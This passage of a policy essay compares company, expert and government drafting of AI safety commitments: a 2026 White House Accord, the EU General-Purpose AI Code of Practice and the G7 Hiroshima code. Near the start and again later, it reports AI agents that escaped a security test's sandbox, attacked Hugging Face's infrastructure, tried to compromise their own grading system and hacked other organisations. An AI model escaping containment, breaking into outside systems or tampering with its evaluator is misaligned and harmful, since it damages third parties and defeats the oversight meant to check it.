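A developer's engineers know which tools a model can reach, what went wrong in recent tests and which safeguards are easy to add, whereas an outside drafter would have to ask them.

The first of the Accord's four layers, monitoring models, reflects some of this knowledge. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Under the text quoted by The Western Journal, each company must also stop its models from hacking into computer systems or gaining access to them by unintended routes. The companies had recent experience of this. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped the closed environment of a security test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's briefing, recounts that hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,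 and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

But the same incident counts against the first premise, because OpenAI evidently did not know its own model well enough to prevent it. Knowledge inside a company may also fail to reach the people who negotiate for it, and a chief executive drafting a commitment can leave out what they do know. Basu notes that on the day of the Accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

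The internal team in the second layer and the external auditor in the third both check whether the controls are "operating as intended". The auditor compares the controls with the company's own intentions and is not asked to judge whether they are strong enough for the risk, so a developer with modest controls that work properly could pass.

The team and the auditor report to the board committee, which is the fourth layer, and the Accord does not require their reports to go beyond that committee. A company could receive a damning audit and never tell the public or the government.

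The Accord also sets no penalty for breaking it, although a regulator might treat a broken public promise as consumer deception (see the section on checking). Each company picks its own auditor, and no rule limits the choice. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, a non-profit evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies, has a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. This doesn't show that either evaluator is biased, but the Accord would allow an arrangement like Accenture's, and an auditor earning $200 million a year from one client has an obvious reason to keep that client happy.

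The companies knew of at least two proposals that were more demanding than Zuckerberg's draft, so ignorance does not explain these gaps. The FINRA-style body would have given testing to an organisation that no single developer chose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents.

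Amodei and Google signed the Accord anyway. With a draft circulating and a presidential lunch a few days away, a company that wanted more had to accept the text or be conspicuously absent. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

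### Whether companies keep promises they wrote

The second premise is plausible because people who have argued over a text understand it and find it awkward to call it unreasonable later. It is too early to know whether the Accord's signatories will keep to it, so the evidence has to come from another industry.

The best-studied precedent is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies came under pressure to show they could run their plants safely. Canadian producers started the programme, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. The industry wrote the codes of practice, which covered subjects including pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning. Association members had to take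 part, but each assessed its own progress. In its first decade the programme required no outside inspection and had no explicit penalties.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They studied about 3,600 American facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Their emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity. Because large plants normally emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they compared each facility with what they would expect from one of its size in its part of the industry.

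King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully report progress while lagging behind non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

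Their study was observational, so the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. Later research mostly supports them on pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data on more than 3,000 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade associations' programmes. They found that Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, but a forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules did not.

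Accidents are the exception. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. Accidents probably differ from emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies seem to keep promises they wrote when breaking them would harm the company itself.

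If that pattern holds for AI, the Accord's promise about hacking has a fair chance of being kept, because a developer whose model breaks into another company's computers is embarrassed within days and could be sued. A promise to spend months testing for a rare catastrophe is more like the promise to cut emissions, since rivals gain from the delay and the public bears most of the risk.

The chemical association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The Accord has included outside auditors from the start, so it improves on the programme that King and Lenox studied, but it has no power to expel members comparable to the forestry programme's.

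### What companies can agree in days

The Accord is the best evidence for the third premise. It was signed about a week after the dinner, faster than any intergovernmental body could have managed.

Some of the guests at the lunch did not sign, although Zuckerberg called the document an accord "that the whole industry could come to". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. It is easy to understand why AMD did not sign, as the text is about training and deploying frontier models, although Nvidia is also mainly a chipmaker and did sign. It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon, two of the industry's largest companies, did not, since both had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments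 and the New Delhi ones. Their reasons are not public.

Speed also came from leaving the details for later. The September text had no dates, and the government supplied them only after two months. On December 3, 2026, the six signatories met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

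| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

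These dates partly make up for the government's small role in the drafting, because they make compliance easier to check than it was under the 2023 commitments. From January 1, anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted.

The task force added deadlines to the companies' clauses but left the wording largely unchanged. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are each company's "internal standards", according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for an auditor to apply. The board committees are to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so they may have little to review at their first meetings.

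A government could use such meetings to seek more substantive commitments, for example by asking companies to publish a summary of each audit. But it would be asking for additions to a text that the companies had already received credit for signing. The government would still have strong leverage, because the Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

### The antitrust problem

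Competitors who write rules together also risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

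If developers agree that each will hire an auditor, the agreement probably carries little antitrust risk, because each can still release whatever it likes whenever it likes. If they agree not to release any model above a certain level of capability until it has passed certain tests, they are agreeing to keep products off the market. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output and therefore illegal per se.

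Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harms are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to be willing to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

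Stronger promises carry more legal risk. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who can trigger the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact but still risky. Features that would make a pact credible, such as verification and consequences for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

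In an essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging", and in a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

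On September 18 four consumers sued all four companies. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance, and the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are false.

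Companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest firms would be protecting themselves from competition. His worry is reasonable, because a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival's model can reach the market, as aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

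Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects other officials' answers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.

Kanter is probably right about most safety work. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies issued a statement to reassure companies sharing technical information about cyber threats, and developers could use similar guidance on sharing information about dangerous flaws in models. Such guidance would not cover an agreement about the pace of development, which is what the companies wanted to discuss.

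General guidance is also missing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The old guidelines would not have helped much. Their safe zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* notes, and the leading developers together must have far more. New guidance would bind only the federal agencies, so consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

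Antitrust law may help explain why the Accord has controls and audits but no thresholds, though Trump's opposition to slowing down would have been a sufficient reason on its own. The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and their legal risk grows as those standards come closer to determining when a model may be released. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord and attended its December meeting. His presence may reassure the companies about the FTC, but it would not stop a private lawsuit.

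Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The government would then draft the commitment to stop, which is the one competitors are least free to draft together. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

Companies would still have to supply much of the knowledge. But the first premise shows only that a drafter should consult them, not that they should write the first draft. Someone else could write it and ask the companies which clauses are unworkable. That would take longer than a week, and the companies might feel less attached to the result, but they would have to justify removing any safeguard.

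## Drafting by independent experts

In 2024 and 2025, thirteen independent experts wrote the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and companies that disliked a clause had to persuade them to change it. The code is much longer and more specific than any commitments the White House or the summit hosts obtained, and most of the leading Western developers signed it.

The experts may not deserve all the credit, because the code explains how to comply with a law that companies must obey whether or not they sign.

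### The law behind the code

In EU law, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and go into many products. How to regulate such models was one of the last disputes in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy feared that early rules would hold back start-ups such as Mistral, while the European Parliament wanted a full set of legal duties. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Zenner and Kutterer describe the compromise, which left the details to codes and technical standards. Kai Zenner worked on the negotiations as an adviser to a member of the Parliament.

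Articles 53 and 55 of the Act set out the duties. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train a model.

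EU product laws usually leave such details to European standards bodies, where industry experts do most of the work. Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that this would have taken too long because the duties were to apply from August 2025. Article 56 of the EU AI Act therefore provides for a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would organise the drafting and involve companies, experts and civil society. If no code was ready by August 2, 2025, the AI Office could set the rules itself (Caroli, *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, CSIS), so companies that walked out would have left the drafting to their regulator.

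### What went wrong in 2018

The EU had already used a code of practice for online disinformation, which platforms and advertisers first agreed in 2018 as a form of self-regulation. According to Zenner and Kutterer, many auditors had the impression that the companies had committed to the minimum and were doing too little, too late. Commission officials then pressed the companies to do better, brought in civil society groups, and "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair. A revised code followed in 2022, and the AI Office used that experience as a blueprint.

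Officials understandably wanted an independent chair. When companies run the meetings, they can drop a clause that none of them likes without anyone having to argue against it, but an independent chair can keep it on the agenda (the section on chairing covers what else a neutral chair can do). For the AI code, the AI Office also asked the chairs to write the text.

But the precedent is weak evidence for independent chairs, because more than the chair changed between 2018 and 2022. EU lawmakers were also completing the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission fine large platforms, and the companies that accepted a stricter disinformation code knew that this law was coming.

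### Choosing the drafters

The AI Office convened the process and acted as its secretariat, inviting participants, organising meetings, coordinating discussions and recording the results. Caroli reports that the Office first leaned towards working in private and changed its mind after public and political pressure.

After a call for expressions of interest, the European Commission appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, gender and geographic diversity, and independence, "including absence of financial interests". The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

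The thirteen split into four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three wrote rules only for the most capable models: one on assessing systemic risks, one on technical safeguards, and one on how companies should organise their risk management.

The argument for using independent experts as drafters is that they combine the knowledge of companies with the independence of campaign groups. An academic who builds AI models can judge a company's claim that a test is impossible, and earns nothing by accepting it. Zenner and Kutterer add that internationally known experts would make it easier for companies outside the EU to accept the result.

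One objection is that experts don't represent anyone. No voter or participant chose these thirteen, and the office that appointed them would later enforce the rules. A ban on financial interests also doesn't exclude people with other commitments, such as a strong professional view about how dangerous AI is. And academics have not seen developers' unreleased models or internal test results. The drafters consulted very widely, which dealt with this lack of inside knowledge and partly with the lack of representation.

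### Nearly 1,000 participants and three drafts

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on September 30, 2024. According to Caroli, academics and individual experts made up more than two thirds of attendees, industry 21% and providers of general-purpose models 4%. The chairs received 427 written submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

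Participants could also speak at working group meetings. In the first round, they commented, asked the chairs questions and answered the chairs' questions through interactive polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs briefed members of the European Parliament and the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states.

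The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that model providers, as the code's main addressees, would also meet the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round. These workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets attendees use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised the other participants in the drafting process high-level minutes.

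The chairs published the first draft on November 14, 2024. They acknowledged that they had not had time to develop detailed proposals, and printed open questions beside many of the measures. Participants had two weeks to comment. The second draft, published on December 19, was twice as long and included indicators for measuring compliance. The third was due in mid-February but appeared on March 11, 2025. It dropped the indicators and set out two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with the most capable models.

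The Act required a final text of the code by May 2, 2025. Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, notes that the Commission published it on July 10, just over three weeks before the duties took effect. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Independent experts wrote the code, but the chairs could not adopt it themselves. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that it was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

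### How comments changed the clause on outside testing

All three drafts and the final text include a promise to have outsiders test a model before release. Companies and campaigners disagreed about this promise more sharply than about most others, and the chairs published explanations of their changes, so its history is unusually easy to follow.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would commit signatories, in broad terms, to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators. The chairs asked participants which evaluators would be appropriate and when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

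Some respondents wanted a stricter rule and others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few competent evaluators. They also feared that compulsory testing would become a system in which nobody could release a model without an outsider's prior approval.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited the promise to use outside assessors to two situations. A signatory would need them if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' advice if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. Caroli said this was probably the draft's most notable concession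 to industry.

The third draft moved back towards a general rule, under which outsiders would assess every systemic risk the company had identified unless the model was a safe derivative of an earlier one or at least as safe as another model on the market. The chairs also tightened the comparison between models. A model would not count as similarly safe if it had new capabilities, scored higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, or could cause serious harm in a new way that the company could foresee.

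But providers gained on other points. They had until November 2, 2025 to find assessors, because many respondents still thought there were too few assessors available. They could refuse an assessor who would not protect trade secrets, even if that left them without one. The draft's list of assessor qualifications also no longer included contractual protection of the assessor's impartiality or a policy on conflicts of interest.

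According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final text requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model unless it has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company cannot secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards.

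| Version | When outsiders test | If nobody suitable is available |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Before deployment, to a "sufficient" extent | Not addressed |
| Second draft, December 2024 | If the model may add new risk, or the company lacks expertise | Company tests alone and explains why |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Always, unless the model is a safe derivative or similarly safe | Company must allow for the added uncertainty when judging the risk |
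| Final text, July 2025 | Always, unless the model is comparably safe | Company is exempt after reasonable efforts |

The companies' comments led to exceptions, delays and definitions but did not make the promise voluntary. The final clause is also more demanding than its counterpart in the White House Accord, because the code's evaluators assess the risk from the model itself, while the Accord's auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended.

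The exception for missing evaluators is the clause's main weakness. Frontier developers are the main customers for this kind of testing, so they help determine how many evaluators exist. A developer that approached evaluators late, or offered them little time, might find none available. The "reasonable efforts" requirement is meant to prevent this, but someone has to check what efforts the developer made.

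### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, objected that the process favoured the companies it was supposed to restrain. They pointed to the provider workshops, where companies could talk to the drafters directly, while most participants competed for attention in much larger meetings.

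Other observers had expected this. Before the drafting began, Zenner and Kutterer predicted that companies would still dominate because of the additional workshops. Caroli thought that the most candid exchanges would happen in those workshops and might make the other groups less relevant. But she later worried that civil society and independent experts substantially outnumbered industry. Both concerns are reasonable, since a provider could have a tiny share of the plenary seats and still get a much larger share of the chairs' time.

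The drafts give the campaigners some support. When the chairs explained the testing clause in the second draft, they attributed several concerns to providers and described how they had responded to each. Another example is the interval between reviews of safety frameworks, which was 12 months in the first draft and six months in the second. Providers in particular complained about paperwork, and the chairs returned to 12 months in the third draft.

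It is harder to show that the workshops caused these changes, because providers also sent written comments and the high-level minutes don't record which arguments persuaded the chairs. Companies also did not get everything they asked for. The chairs had a good reason to meet them separately, because only a developer can explain how a clause would affect its training runs. The better remedy would have been to hold equivalent meetings for other groups. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, but the chairs planned these only for the last round, after the structure was settled.

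The two groups also objected to consultants with commercial ties to technology companies helping the AI Office run the process. The rule against financial interests did not cover these consultants because it applied only to chairs. When 354 submissions arrive over a few weeks, the people who sort and summarise them can affect what the drafters notice, so a strict rule for drafters is incomplete without a similar one for their support staff.

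The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, also received a complaint. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend remedies but cannot order it to rewrite a code. The Ombudsman's 2026 inquiry into energy reporting is a separate case.

### The complaint about overreach and haste

Industry thought the chairs had invented duties that the Act does not contain, with outside testing the leading example. When the first draft appeared, The Decoder observed that the Act did not provide for such external audits. The chairs relied on recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Companies read this as a choice between the two, but the chairs thought it required outside testing in some cases, which they specified in the second draft.

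The companies had a fair textual argument on this clause, although a code that merely repeated the Act would have been useless. Caroli, who was broadly sympathetic to the project, agreed with them about a different measure. She thought the second draft went beyond both the letter and the intention of the Act by requiring providers to ensure that businesses building on their models evaluated them just as rigorously.

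Companies also called some demands unworkable. But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements. He had other worries about the draft.

The charge that the drafting was rushed is easier to prove, since the chairs said much the same in their first draft. Two weeks is very little time for a small company or charity to study a technical document, and the late final text left companies little time to decide whether to sign. But the legislators had set a timetable that forced the chairs to either finish late or leave the text incomplete, and they finished somewhat late.

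### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by August 1, 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral were among them, and Anthropic is also on the Commission's list.

Meta announced on July 18 that it would not sign the EU code, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and would later sign those from New Delhi and the Accord that its own chief executive drafted. The EU code is the only one of the five that Meta rejected, the only one known to have independent drafters, and the only one tied to a law. It is therefore unclear from Meta's refusal whether it minded the independent drafting or the link to a law more.

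xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and their copyright provisions an overreach. The three-chapter structure made this possible. If the code had been a single document, the EU might have lost xAI's signature on safety because of a dispute about copyright.

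No major Chinese developer is on the list. An earlier version of the European Commission's page named 28 full signatories, but the number had fallen to 21 by September 2026. Eight organisations, all small and none of them frontier developers, were no longer listed, and one had joined.

The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. Meta, which did not sign, must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The law firm UGGC Avocats reports in *AI Act* (2025) that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign.

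### After the experts left

The duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach during that year as very cooperative.

In February 2026 the signatories formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at the taskforce's fourth meeting on July 17. Such a clause in a company's safety framework may let it go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate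 safeguards.

Such a clause can matter as much as anything in the code, because a developer that invokes it freely can escape its own limits whenever a rival behaves badly. Yet it was the regulator and the companies that discussed it. Independent experts controlled the code's wording until July 2025, but they don't have comparable influence over how it is interpreted in practice.

The chairs seem to have expected trouble at this stage. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because the staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

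The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two days before the powers took effect, the trade press carried OpenAI's account of how its practices match the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

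OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Companies had fought over the clause on external evaluations.

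By November the Commission was less satisfied with what it knew. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the AI Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That would be a problem for any reporting rule, regardless of who drafted it. (The section on checking compares compliance with other commitments.)

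The European Commission is still explaining the text. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets the wording of a single commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for risk, and turns it into a checklist. The commitment's meaning was evidently still not obvious after a year of practice.

### The experts or the law

The law better explains why companies signed. They would have had the same basic duties without the code, and signing offered a more predictable way to meet them. They also knew during the drafting that the AI Office could write rules if the process failed. If the same thirteen people had published the same text as private citizens, developers would have had little reason to accept outside testing on those terms, especially before their rivals did.

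The Act does not explain why the code requires outside testing. It mentions such testing only as one option, in its preamble and in an annex that lists what providers must document. Some participants wanted the testing to be voluntary, and companies drafting the code under the same law would probably have made it so. The chairs were able to keep the requirement through three rounds of objections partly because their jobs did not depend on pleasing the companies, and partly because a company that withdrew would still have been subject to the Act.

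The drafters may even have influenced how officials read the law. In her November remarks, Virkkunen said the Act itself requires very capable models to be tested by external experts. Her reading seems stronger than the Act's wording supports, and it resembles the rule the chairs wrote. If the AI Office enforces the Act that way, Meta could have to comply with much of the clause without having signed it.

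A government that copied the EU's drafting method without its law should expect a better text than companies would write, but fewer signatures. If it had a similar law but let companies draft, it should expect the signatures and a weaker text. Both predictions are extrapolations from one case, and the disinformation code can't be used to test them because its independent chair and the new law arrived at about the same time.

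Better evidence may come from the EU. The code is a temporary measure until European standards for these models are ready, and industry experts are usually the largest group in the bodies that write such standards. The drafters will change while the law behind the text stays largely the same. If the standard makes outside testing optional, that will be a good sign that it survived in the code because of the independent experts.

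## Drafting by governments

Experts wrote the EU's code under a statute, but governments sometimes write rules themselves without one. Officials from several countries agree on how AI companies should behave, publish the text and ask the companies to follow it. A Japanese or French official can help write such a rule for OpenAI but can't order the company to obey it.

Government drafting removes the main objection to company drafting, which is that people are writing rules for their own employer. But once the text is published, a company that did not help write it and has no legal duty to follow it can carry on as before.

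### The Hiroshima code

The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States, joined by the EU) started a joint process on AI at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On October 30 they published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems.

No official account names a single drafter of the G7 code. On May 31 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition and digital chief, announced that the EU and the United States were preparing a voluntary code to propose jointly to the G7, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023). Over the summer the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, drafted a report on the risks of generative AI. On September 7 G7 (2023) ministers listed ten possible principles for the code to build on. A Japanese official, Yoichi Iida, chaired the working group that reached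 the final agreement, according to his biography on the Asia Tech x Singapore conference website.

The European Commission opened a consultation on the draft principles on October 13 and gave outsiders only one week to comment. The final version was published ten days after the consultation closed. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, replied for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that people harmed by AI systems would have no regulator or court to turn to under a voluntary text, which remained true of the final version.

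The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for developers, who should assess and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing, and monitor released systems for vulnerabilities and misuse. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose their risk management policies. They should also protect model weights from hackers and insiders, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. The remaining actions concern research on risks, work on problems such as climate change and global health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

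Much of the G7 text resembles the promises that seven companies had made to President Biden that July, and several passages match the full text of those promises, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), almost word for word. Both documents ask developers to consider how a model could help someone find and exploit software flaws, while "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Both call for an insider threat programme as strong as the one protecting a company's most valuable trade secrets. The G7 version also keeps the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", although no organisation had yet committed to it.

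So the companies did influence the Hiroshima code, at one remove. But the officials also changed what they borrowed:

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative models more powerful than any yet released | "The most advanced AI systems", with no threshold |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Companies commit to offering them | Companies are "encouraged to consider" them |
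| Labelling AI content | Companies commit to it for audio and images | Companies should do it for AI content generally, where feasible |
| Risk management policies | No separate promise | Companies should adopt and disclose them |
| Copyright | Not mentioned | Companies are "encouraged" to adopt safeguards |
| Who agreed to the text | Seven companies | Seven governments and the EU |

The governments' text is broader and, in places, softer. It could be broader because no company had to accept each line. It is probably softer for several reasons. Officials who are unsure what a clause would cost a developer have reason to add "where appropriate", and the code also had to suit countries with very different plans for regulation. The EU was finishing a binding law while the United States was relying on pledges. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de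 la Osa, 2025) compares the members' AI rules and treats the code as a step towards a common framework. Bringing governments closer together is a reasonable aim, but a company may not be able to carry out a text written for that purpose.

### Why no companies signed

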